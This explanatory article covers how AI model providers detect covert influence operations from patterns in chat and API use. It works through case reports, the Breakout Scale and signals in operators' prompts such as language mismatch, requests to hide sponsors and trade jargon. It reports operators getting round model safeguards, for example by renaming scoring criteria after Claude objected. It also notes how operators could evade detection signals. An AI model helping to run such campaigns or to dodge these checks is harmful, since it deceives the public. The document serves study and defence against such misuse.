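# Detecting coordinated influence operations from patterns in model API usage

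## What is an influence operation, and what can a model provider see of it?

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and marketing firms run such operations, mostly through fake social media accounts and fake news sites, and many now use AI models to draft plans and write posts. The model often runs on the servers of a provider, a company that offers access to it, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude. The provider then receives every request the operators send, and sometimes notices a campaign before the public has seen any of it. Both companies publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and stopped.

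### Who is speaking, and whether it is true

In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) defined influence operations as efforts to influence public or political debate and decision-making that rely at least partly on covert activity, so a fully open campaign does not qualify. He used "disinformation" only for the deliberate spreading of false information.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who sets up a hundred fake profiles, each made to look like a normal resident of some country, and uses them all to post in favour of the same political view over a week. Even if every post is accurate, readers are deceived, because they think a hundred people hold the view when perhaps one client does.

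Whether a statement is true doesn't determine whether it is part of an influence operation. Russian military intelligence used an invented activist persona to leak genuine emails from the Democratic National Committee in 2016. By contrast, the actor Woody Harrelson was speaking for himself when he shared on Instagram the false claim that 5G networks might worsen the spread of COVID-19. Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, said in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that most of what manipulation campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political speech if real supporters posted it.

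Facebook does remove what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while misrepresenting who runs them. The company, now Meta, has changed the definition several times. An earlier version covered only operators who primarily sought to manipulate public debate. The current version, in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, has no such condition. It requires that false identities be central to the operation and that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or look authentic. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour therefore overlaps only partly with influence operations. Anthropic's hundred citizens fit both terms. A ring of fake accounts with nothing political to promote could meet Meta's definition without being an influence operation. A lone fake journalist who emails politicians is an influence operation, but there is hardly any coordination to detect.

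The boundaries of an influence operation are also unclear. The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020), argues that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree". Political campaigns routinely ask real supporters to post the same message on the same day. Real people also pass on memes without knowing that an operation made them. This is one reason Facebook concluded, in a report quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, that content "isn't a reliable signal" of who belongs to an operation. The problem is worse for a model provider, because a request for a short, angry comment about electricity bills looks the same whoever sends it.

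### One campaign from plan to audience

According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients probably ran the campaign that OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon." The operators used VPNs (services that relay traffic through another country) to reach their ChatGPT accounts because OpenAI does not allow access from China.

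OpenAI could see some of the operators' planning because they did it in ChatGPT. They had it write and polish internal work reports, and they uploaded a document setting out their strategy for influencing opinion and building accounts that platforms would not detect. One report, which dealt only with Facebook, recommended believable everyday personas, backup accounts, a mix of ordinary posts and paid ads, and interactions between the team's own accounts that would look like organic interest.

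The operators then prompted in Simplified Chinese for text in English and Chinese, written in the voices of Americans of various backgrounds and of Chinese immigrants in the US, including students, mothers and clerks. For the American audience, they wanted comments and comic strips about a power grid operator's capacity auctions, in which it pays generators to be available at times of peak demand. The message was that AI data centres push up auction prices and households pay for it. The facts came from a legitimate regional newspaper. The operators also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

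Then apparently fake accounts on X posted the comments and images alongside links to real news stories. OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity.

OpenAI could follow this last part only by matching public posts against what its models had produced. X could see more of this stage. In August 2026 it announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, some 200 of which posted about American AI and energy policy. Renée DiResta, who used to study such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, thinks this looks like part of the same operation. DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that platforms see network addresses, login patterns, devices and connections among accounts. Those can place a network in China without establishing who runs it or whether the government directs it. In this case OpenAI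 knew more about the operators than X had disclosed, because the operators had described their work to a chatbot.

| Stage | What the model provider sees | What the social platform sees | What neither sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plans and reports that operators draft, edit or upload | Nothing yet | Meetings, contracts, plans made without the model |
| Personas | Requests for biographies, pictures or a voice to write in | Sign-up details, once the accounts exist | Identities still held in reserve |
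| Writing | Prompts and outputs | Nothing until someone posts | Text from human writers or other models |
| Posting | Public posts, like any other reader | Account, device, network address and time of each post | Private groups and other services |
| Amplification | Code for running accounts, if the model wrote it | Likes, reposts and links between accounts | Payments to outside promoters |
| Audience | Public engagement counts | Views and reactions on that platform | Whether anyone changed their mind |

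How much of an operation a provider can see varies from case to case. Anthropic says its visibility ends once an operation goes live, but in one case it could see much of the amplification stage. It banned an account behind a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform's operators had used the coding tool Claude Code to build dashboards for about a thousand fake X accounts, and the activity Anthropic saw included a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic could not check the view counts on the dashboards, because the operators' own software had produced them.

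A provider can also miss the middle of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI saw the proposal and the later reports, but none of the production. Nimmo, who now investigates misuse at OpenAI, gave a milder example in OpenAI's recorded talk *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025). A Russian operation had ChatGPT write video scripts and prompts, then apparently made the videos with another company's tool.

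### What the provider's records can contain

A provider's evidence about a customer is more varied than the text of the conversations. It may hold:

- Registration and payment details, such as an email address, a phone number or a card. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, and the Iranian propaganda workers it caught had verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers.
- The network address of each connection, which may belong to a VPN, and sometimes details of the device.
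- The time of every request. One group of ChatGPT accounts, which drafted suspicious emails to American officials and policy analysts, was active mostly during mainland Chinese business hours.
- The system prompt: standing instructions that apply to a whole session, for instance the persona to adopt or the format to return.
- The user prompts and the model's outputs, including requests the model refused.
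- Tool calls, where the model asks to run a program, search the web or edit a file, and the results that come back.
- Files the customer uploads. Several operations in Anthropic's report kept their doctrine in text files and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

The provider's storage periods and the customer's contract determine how much of this an investigator can still read. An operator who runs a downloadable model on private hardware leaves none of it with a provider.

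No single item proves much, since many people use VPNs and many people in China work office hours. The operators of the Iranian accounts hid their location from the network logs but undermined that precaution by repeatedly naming their institutions and roles in conversation.

### Chat accounts, API customers and the people behind them

Which of these records exist depends on how the customer reaches the model. Most people use a chat product such as the ChatGPT website. The provider built it, so the provider knows the account, the login and the connection, and usually sees a person typing. That person may paste in a boss's instructions or ask for a weekly report, revealing a purpose that is absent from the finished propaganda.

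A customer's own software sends requests to a model through the API (application programming interface). The provider sees a paying customer, a secret key that identifies the software's requests, and the requests, often in great numbers and with the same system prompt each time. The requests may include little stray conversation to learn from, but their instructions can be very explicit because a program needs them spelled out. For example, an operator in Bangladesh connected to Claude's API with a script named "fake_news_3.py", which requested fabricated stories in fixed batches.

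An API customer's app may have its own end users. Someone who chats with a shop's support bot, for example, has no account with the model's provider. The provider receives that person's messages, but they normally come from the shop's server under the shop's API key, with no name or home IP address unless the shop passes on some identifier.

A fraud case illustrates all three positions. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes "Date Bait", a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, for which OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. Staff used the chat accounts to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and to write status reports on each victim. In isolated cases, users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. The API access powered automated conversations with the targets, who were end users. A provider would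 know them only through what they said to the bot.

An influence operator is hard for a model provider to trace when the operator is an end user of someone else's app. Someone who writes fake comments through a general-purpose writing app shares that app's API key with its honest customers. The prompts may still look odd, but the provider has to ask the app's owner who sent them. Anthropic reports that some operators reached Claude through third-party services that masked their network addresses. Most of the influence cases described here involved chat accounts or lack a clear account of how the operators accessed the model, so they are weak evidence about how visible an operator behind someone else's API key would be.

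### Actor, behaviour, content

Investigators commonly sort what they know about an operation into actors, behaviour and content, following François (2019), *Actors, Behaviors, Content*. The actor is whoever knowingly runs the campaign, such as a military intelligence service. Behaviour means the deceptive techniques used to make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts and paid engagement. Content is the material the campaign spreads. François observed that American public debate had focused on actors, governments on content, and technology companies on behaviour.

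Her example of all three together is a hoax from September 2014. Twitter accounts that seemed unconnected spread news of a toxic chemical leak in Louisiana, with videos and a dedicated website. Officials soon established that the content was false. The coordination between the accounts became clear later, and the US government and the platforms took years to confirm that the actor was the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" in Saint Petersburg.

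Model providers often see the content first, before anyone publishes it. If the operators reveal enough about themselves, providers may also be able to identify the actor. Providers know least about behaviour on the social platform, which seems to matter most for reach. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and it attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

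Others have extended the list for similar reasons. According to Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation*, Alexandre Alaphilippe argued for adding a D for distribution. A 2020 Carnegie Endowment framework adds degree and effect.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both grade how far an operation spread using the scale Nimmo published in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The scale is based on two observable features, insertion points and breakouts. An insertion point is a community where the operators plant their material. A breakout is the moment when people outside the operation carry that material somewhere new.

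| Category | Condition | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish campaign of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | One platform with breakout, or several without | "Spamouflage", a pro-Chinese network on three platforms whose only reactions came from its own accounts |
| Three | Breakouts on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
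| Four | Mainstream media carry the material | The *Los Angeles Times* embedding tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The leaked Democratic emails, after which senior party staff resigned |

A rating describes an operation at one moment, and it can later rise or fall. It measures only potential impact. Nimmo puts the Internet Research Agency in Category Six for May 2016, when it organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen protesters turned up on one side and perhaps sixty on the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo says one cannot tell whether the Russians succeeded without knowing what they wanted.

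Providers do not always apply the categories as he wrote them. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation a Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms. But it found no evidence that the videos reached an audience beyond the accounts that carried them, which the original wording would make a Two unless some of those accounts belonged to outsiders. This makes it risky to compare ratings between threat reports.

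*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues, more fundamentally, that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but fits others badly. In one of Anthropic's cases, the operators cloned a real activist's account and used it to talk live with his contacts inside Iran. Such an operation could seriously harm a handful of people and still stay in Category One. The scale is also hard to apply when a provider bans the accounts while the operators are still building the operation. There is no breakout to measure, and nobody can tell from a low rating whether the ban stopped the campaign or it would have failed anyway.

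## What have providers reported finding?

Most of what the public knows about influence operators' use of commercial AI models comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies have described roughly forty operations since 2024, though some may be the same operation reported by both. Most reached few people, and those that reached more usually had help from news outlets or radio.

### The reports since 2024

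In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft published an early joint account of state-linked hacking groups. OpenAI published its first report on influence operations that May. It described five operations, two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one run by a commercial firm in Israel. OpenAI rated none of them above Category Two.

For the next two years, OpenAI mostly reported influence operations in collections that also covered hacking and fraud. Its February 2025 collection included *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025), about accounts, probably in China, that wrote English comments and Spanish news articles. The October 2025 collection covered two influence operations, three hacking cases and scams. The February 2026 collection included "Fish Food", a set of accounts that Glavnoe's *OpenAI banned a set of accounts that generated Russian propaganda content* connects to Rybar,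 a Russian media network on Telegram and X.

Since June 2026 OpenAI has also published influence reports that each cover a single theme. The June report was about Chinese campaigns on American technology policy, and the August report was about a supposed think tank promoted from Russia. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes a Russian operation that hid behind a research centre and an Iranian one that hid behind invented journalists. By then OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, or about one a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

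Anthropic began publishing threat reports later, in March 2025, and its first report discussed a single commercial network. Its September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence cases.

Google has given less detail. In January 2025 its threat intelligence group described how influence operators used Gemini, Google's AI model, for research, translation and drafting. It attributed about three quarters of that use to Iranian groups. It sorted the activity mainly by country and gave no Breakout ratings. Microsoft often writes about Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda, including propaganda made with AI, but has said little about what influence operators do with the models it hosts. Meta's threat reports cover fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram rather than what people ask its AI models.

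xAI, Mistral and Chinese providers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published little or nothing comparable. This gap matters because operators don't stick to one model. The Chinese law-enforcement operation in OpenAI's February 2026 report also used local Chinese models, as CyberScoop noted, and no provider has published that half of the story.

### The cases of 2025 and 2026

The table leaves out some of OpenAI's 2025 cases. Anthropic often does not say how an operator accessed Claude. A dash means no rating is listed.

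| Report | Operation | Origin | Access | Main use of the model | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Feb 2025 | Sponsored Discontent | China (likely) | ChatGPT | Comments and news articles | – |
| Anthropic, Mar 2025 | Commercial network | Undisclosed | Not stated | Running fake accounts for clients | – |
| OpenAI, Jun 2025 | Vague Focus | China (likely) | ChatGPT | Posts and approaches to individuals | Low Two |
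| OpenAI, Oct 2025 | Stop News | Russia | ChatGPT | Video scripts and prompts | Three (2024 rating) |
| OpenAI, Oct 2025 | Nine—emdash Line | China | ChatGPT | Social media posts | – |
| OpenAI, Feb 2026 | Law-enforcement user | China | ChatGPT | Editing status reports | – |
| OpenAI, Feb 2026 | Fish Food | Russia (at least in part) | ChatGPT | Content for the Rybar network | – |
| OpenAI, Jun 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | China (likely) | ChatGPT | Comments, comic strips, work reports | Two |
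| OpenAI, Jun 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | China (likely) | ChatGPT | Comments and cartoons | One |
| OpenAI, Aug 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia (very likely) | ChatGPT | Promotional posts and replies | Low Three |
| Anthropic, Sep 2026 | Central African radio | Russia | Not stated | Scripts, posts, staff management | Four |
| Anthropic, Sep 2026 | Fake local newsrooms | France | Not stated | Rewriting news for about 70 sites | Two |
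| Anthropic, Sep 2026 | Malaysian election platform | Turkey | Claude Code | Building software to run fake accounts | Two |
| Anthropic, Sep 2026 | State-media desks | Russia | Not stated | Drafting and translating news copy | None given |
| Anthropic, Sep 2026 | Propaganda institutions | Iran | Not stated | Plans, manuals and posts | Three |
| Anthropic, Sep 2026 | Pro-Awami League news | Bangladesh | API | Fabricated stories in batches | Three |
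| Anthropic, Sep 2026 | Iranian exile opposition | Several operators, location not stated | Shared agent platform | Impersonation, profiling, posts | Two |
| Anthropic, Sep 2026 | Kenyan political tweets | Kenya | Not stated | Batches of 50 tweets | One |
| Anthropic, Sep 2026 | Anti-Muslim Brotherhood campaign | United Arab Emirates | Operator's own platform | Briefs, dossiers, UN testimony | Three |
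| OpenAI, Oct 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | ChatGPT | Internal reports | Five |
| OpenAI, Oct 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | ChatGPT | Polishing articles, pitching editors | Four (articles), Two (comments) |

### Agencies and newsrooms

Several of these operators were doing paid work for someone else. Anthropic traced the seventy fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Some signs pointed to one or more customers with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic couldn't confirm who they were. The Kenyan operator used the same template for political tweets and retail brand advertising. In the Malaysian case, the Istanbul technology company behind the platform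 also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

OpenAI likewise thought that the Iranian articles looked like the work of a hired firm. Hired operators make attribution harder because an investigator who has identified the agency may still not know who the client is. The politics of the content may not help much to reveal the client if the agency writes for both sides.

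Other operators added AI to an existing newsroom. The Central African case centred on Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Russian mercenary company Wagner created in 2017. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to turn talking points into scripts and posts. The operator also used it to write staff contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", to score employees' articles against political criteria, and to recommend whom to fire.

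The people working for Russian state media used Claude more like a sub-editor, for headlines, captions and translated articles. This case fits the definition of an influence operation less well, since RT and Sputnik are openly Russian outlets. Most of the deception came from other outlets, which repeated the same claims so that they seemed independently confirmed. One operator told Claude to drop its warnings that some claims were unverified.

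### The International Burke Institute

In OpenAI's August 2026 case, the model handled only a small part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The operators prompted in Russian for posts and replies, mostly in English, and told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian. The posts and replies appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. One operator also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government.

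The articles on the institute's website did not come from ChatGPT. The site offered a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good, polemical reports on France, Germany and the EU, and a large amount of academic writing. OpenAI sampled 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Some named the wrong author, including an article on migration that carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

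Another article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition. OpenAI concluded that the text was probably machine-translated from a Slavic language.

Journalists and scholars could check much of this for themselves. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whom the site listed as an expert, told the reporter she had no connection with it. Other listed experts had died before the institute existed. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (Council on Foreign Relations) adds that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. After OpenAI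 published its findings, the site replaced the food scientist's name with the name of one of the real authors.

The link to Russia is harder to check because it rests largely on account records that only OpenAI holds. In a statement, the institute insisted that it is a legitimate think tank and argued that other people citing its work does not prove cooperation, funding or a common purpose. That is fair in general, but it doesn't explain the copied articles. OpenAI also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not determine how they, the institute and the operators in Russia were related. The public evidence that the website misrepresented its experts is therefore much stronger than the evidence about who ran it.

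### Small audiences, and some larger ones

The Burke Institute's posts typically drew few views, though its Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three. Of the fifteen rated operations in the table, seven are in Category One or Two and five are in Category Three.

Raw view counts can make an operation look more successful than other measures do. In its follow-up on Stop News, OpenAI (2025) counted about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos, but saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. The operation's main X account had 172 followers.

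Three operations were rated above Category Three, and all of them had news outlets or a broadcaster carrying their material. The Central African one had a daily FM programme. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian one used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles with roughly a dozen outlets. The same operators' social media comments got little response, so OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two.

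The only Category Five operation is Dark Clark, the Russian operation in Latin America. Its operators apparently controlled a research platform, the Social Research Center, through a fake persona named Mia Clark. The centre's local employees produced most of its original content and seem not to have known that they were working for Russians. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that OpenAI called Dark Clark the most complex attempt to run a front identity that the company had disrupted.

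The operators said that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima from an address that seemed to belong to the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The operation was presumably rated a Five because of episodes like this one, in which a politician amplified the story.

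Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, writes that the operators' updates to their bosses provided information about campaigns not previously attributed to Russia. But the updates are an unreliable measure of success. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

OpenAI concludes from its 30 operations that those that get material into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, but the Breakout ratings are poor evidence for it because mainstream media coverage is the condition for Category Four. An operation that plants articles in newspapers will score higher even if hardly anyone reads them. Readership figures would settle the question, but they are scarce. One outlet that ran the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook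 followers, but that doesn't show how many people read the articles.

Getting into a news outlet can also be easier than it sounds. One of the Iranian personas posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before they appear. Some of the Spanish articles from Sponsored Discontent ran as sponsored content, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), so the operators may have bought the space.

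### What the record leaves out

Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity it found. Readers therefore can't infer from the table what an ordinary operation looks like. Advertising agencies and state newsrooms may recur in it because they are common, or because they make better case studies than a lone operator with a few dozen fake accounts.

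Operations that nobody caught are also missing, and they probably differ from the ones in the table. An operator who explains the whole job to a chatbot is easier to catch than one who only asks for fifty comments. Anthropic learned of two of its nine cases, the Central African and the Kenyan, through outside tips, which suggests that its own systems had not detected them.

Geography may also bias the record. An operator in Russia or China breaks OpenAI's rules just by logging in. None of the operations in the table is known to have been run from the United States. American political consultants may not use these models for covert campaigns, or they may be hard to tell apart from ordinary customers.

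Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's case reports give the numbers needed to judge how common the problem is, such as how many accounts the company investigated, how many it cleared, and how many operations it banned without writing about them. OpenAI's one operation a month could be most of the influence operations on ChatGPT or a tiny fraction of them. The rise from one influence case in Anthropic's first report to nine in September 2026 is weak evidence that more operators have turned to Claude, because Anthropic may have looked harder. Google did publish a proportion, the three quarters it attributed to Iranian groups, but without a total, that reveals little about how common the problem is.

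Estimates of an operation's size often depend on what the operators wrote about themselves. For the Chinese law-enforcement operation, CyberScoop notes that there is evidence of only one ChatGPT account. The figures of hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts come from material that the account's user gave to ChatGPT. OpenAI had reasons to take this material seriously, but someone reporting to a superior has an incentive to exaggerate.

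Press coverage can distort the findings further. The Straits Times presented the October 2026 cases as showing how easily states can use AI to spread propaganda "on a mass scale". OpenAI itself judged that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. In Dark Clark, it mostly saw the operators writing internal reports. Quiroz-Gutierrez made a smaller error about the Burke Institute, writing that 34 of the 36 articles were misattributed. OpenAI had found that 34 were copied and that some of those had the wrong author.

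### The companies' interest in what they publish

Providers choose which misuse of their products to disclose, and some disclosures benefit them more than others. Refusals are good publicity, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) put one in its headline, although the same user did get ChatGPT to edit status reports. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic also used its September 2026 report to accuse seven Chinese AI labs, some of them its competitors, of harvesting Claude's outputs to train their own models.

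However, the reports are not pure advertising, since at least one includes a detail that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. Anthropic disclosed that Claude objected to the political weighting in the radio station's staff scores, and that the operator then gave the criteria neutral names and kept scoring.

The conflict of interest is most obvious in OpenAI's June 2026 report. One of its two campaigns, Data Center Bandwagon, attacked data centres, which OpenAI has sought funding to build in the United States. CyberScoop observed that OpenAI "is not a neutral party". The campaigns rated only a One and a Two, yet OpenAI gave them their own report and used it to call AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership".

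The other campaign, Tech and Tariffs, had links to a network of apparently fake accounts that also spread claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI calls those claims "entirely false". It may well be right, but it has an interest in denying them.

OpenAI took some care not to suggest that opposition to data centres is a Chinese invention. It called the debate legitimate, acknowledged that the public already had concerns about energy prices, and said that the campaign did not appear to have shifted opinion. It considered the campaign significant because Chinese operators were testing messages against American AI infrastructure at all. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* was sceptical of the whole affair and said the campaigns had achieved "basically nothing", but it also noted that OpenAI does not blame foreign propaganda for people's dislike of data centres.

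OpenAI's interest is a better reason to question its choice of subject and its framing than to doubt that the accounts existed. X later found suspected Chinese fake accounts posting on the same subjects, which offers some outside support, but X is not fully independent because its owner, Elon Musk, is also building AI data centres.

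## What do operators' requests give away?

Operators mostly give themselves away by explaining their work to the model. A request for an angry comment about electricity bills could come from anyone. A request for a dozen such comments from different invented neighbours is more suspicious, and a request to polish a report on keeping the fake accounts undetected leaves little doubt. A clue is stronger evidence the more often operators produce it compared with other users. Most clues in a request are weak on their own, and a careful operator could avoid nearly all of them.

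### Many voices, one message

In Data Center Bandwagon, the Chinese campaign against American data centres, the operators wanted comments that appeared to come from Americans of many backgrounds, all blaming data centres for their bills. According to OpenAI, they also posed as Chinese immigrants in the US, including workers and investors, and had ChatGPT write messages encouraging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in the US, to talk about American policy failures. Each message looks like fan mail on its own, and the deception only shows when someone reads several and notices that they all came from the same few users.

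The people an operation invents may disagree with each other. Connecticut Public (2025) describes "Sneer Review", another Chinese operation on ChatGPT, whose posts both praised and criticised the Trump administration's dismantling of the US Agency for International Development. The operators often generated a post and then the replies to it, to make the thread look like a real discussion. Searching only for one repeated opinion could miss this, so the more general sign is one user writing every part of a conversation.

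Novelists also ask models to write as invented people, and so do companies that test a slogan on imagined customers. An operator of fake accounts then posts the text under the invented names, but the provider usually can't learn this from the request. Even someone who does post it that way may be an advertiser. The Kenyan operator whom Anthropic banned also turned a promotional message for retail brands into supposedly spontaneous tweets, with a link in every fifth one.

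An operator could hide this signal by asking for one comment per session, or by asking for a single plain comment and having someone reword it elsewhere. Both methods take time, and operators usually use the model to save time. Those who ask for large batches instead leave further traces in the timing and format of their requests.

### The language of the prompt

In the cases OpenAI published between June and October 2026, the operators prompted mainly in their own language, though their audiences mostly read another. Both Chinese clusters used Simplified Chinese. The Burke Institute and Dark Clark operators used Russian, and the Iranians behind the seven invented journalists used Persian. A year earlier, OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) described a probably Iranian operation that used Persian prompts to generate short comments in English and Spanish. X accounts that appeared to be fake then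 posted the comments, posing as residents of the target countries.

A prompt in one language that asks for text in another is, by itself, just translation, one of the most ordinary uses of a chatbot. An exporter in Shenzhen who writes to a customer in Texas produces this pattern every day, but doesn't pretend to be someone else. The relevant sign is a mismatch between the language of the prompt and the person the text supposedly comes from. Software that only identifies languages can't detect this, so an investigator has to read the request. Even this mismatch can be innocent, as when a Chinese screenwriter needs lines for an American character.

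Language mismatch also misses operators who target their own country. The Kenyan and Bangladeshi operators in Anthropic's report wrote for a domestic audience, so they did not need to pose as foreigners. A provider that relied heavily on this signal would therefore find mostly foreign operations, which do make up most of the published record.

Operators could translate their instructions into English before pasting them in, but those with poor English would struggle to check the result. One Telegram channel in the Burke Institute case posed as an American outlet called American Observer. OpenAI found that its profile contained the phrase "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". One of the operators had used ChatGPT for the channel's picture, but presumably no one had used it to write the profile text.

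### Requests to hide something

Some operators ask the model to remove the marks of machine writing. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude drop its usual formatting habits, and the Kenyan one wanted batches of tweets that would pass for grassroots opinion. Such requests are nearly useless as a signal because so many honest people want the same thing. In Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, Naushad UzZaman of Blackbird.AI points out that AI-text detectors have been used to punish students and that many of the results are false. Even a student who has written an honest essay may therefore have good reason to ask for wording that sounds less like a machine.

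Requests to hide a nationality, like those of the Burke Institute operators, are somewhat stronger evidence of an influence operation. Job applicants also want to sound like native speakers, and so do scammers, whom OpenAI found using ChatGPT to write messages that were "less obviously non-native". But most people who want better English just ask for that, and few also ask to hide which country they come from.

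Hiding a sponsor is the strongest of these signals. The fake news site in the Malaysian case republished articles from Chinese and Russian state-aligned outlets with the state attribution removed. In the case Anthropic traced to the United Arab Emirates, the operator ghost-wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council under restrictions that kept any mention of the UAE out of both speeches. Speechwriters and public relations firms also leave out their clients' names, but few honest users need to remove a government's name from its own article.

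A weaker example comes from Tech and Tariffs, the second Chinese cluster in OpenAI's June 2026 report. Its operators asked for political cartoons that showed President Trump but no imagery of China or its leader, Xi Jinping. They may have wanted to hide where the cartoons came from. But drawing Xi is risky for anyone in China, so a private citizen there might give the same instruction.

Operators can easily avoid all of these requests. They can delete the name of a state news agency before pasting in the article, and a short script can do this for thousands of articles.

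### "Water armies" and other trade language

The Tech and Tariffs operators revealed more through their choice of words. They mostly used ChatGPT to produce short comments and cartoons accusing the US of seeking technological dominance. They asked for text in several languages, including Italian, Japanese and Chinese written in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. They also requested large batches of short Chinese comments, some repeating antisemitic tropes or harassing dissidents.

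One user called the accounts they ran a "water army" (水军), a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments, and told the model to write content that would benefit China. Operators in the cluster also asked for assessments of the risk to public opinion from protests, school bullying, crowds in Shanghai and traffic enforcement. Another request was for a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI thought the terminology was typical of people connected with China's public security system, but it could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

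"Water army" is a common expression in Chinese. A journalist investigating paid commenters would use it, and so would a restaurant owner who suspects a rival of buying bad reviews. It was significant here because the user was describing their own accounts. A local official or a sociologist could also have good reasons to ask about school bullying and public opinion.

An operator would lose nothing by dropping the phrase. But people often don't notice their own jargon, so this signal may last longer than the ones operators know about.

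### Reports to the boss

Work reports reveal a lot because they are written to explain the job to someone. In Data Center Bandwagon, the reports discussed how to keep accounts active by anticipating a platform's enforcement. The report on Facebook covered the site's groups, hashtags, advertising tools, recommendation systems and procedures for reporting abuse. It also recommended running the accounts separately so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

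The operators also used the same ChatGPT accounts for clerical tasks, such as extracting usernames and adding X or YouTube links to them. They asked for comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", but the model refused to write personal attacks on him. The request was still useful evidence, because people running a campaign about American electricity prices have no obvious reason to target a Chinese dissident unless they also serve the Chinese government's priorities.

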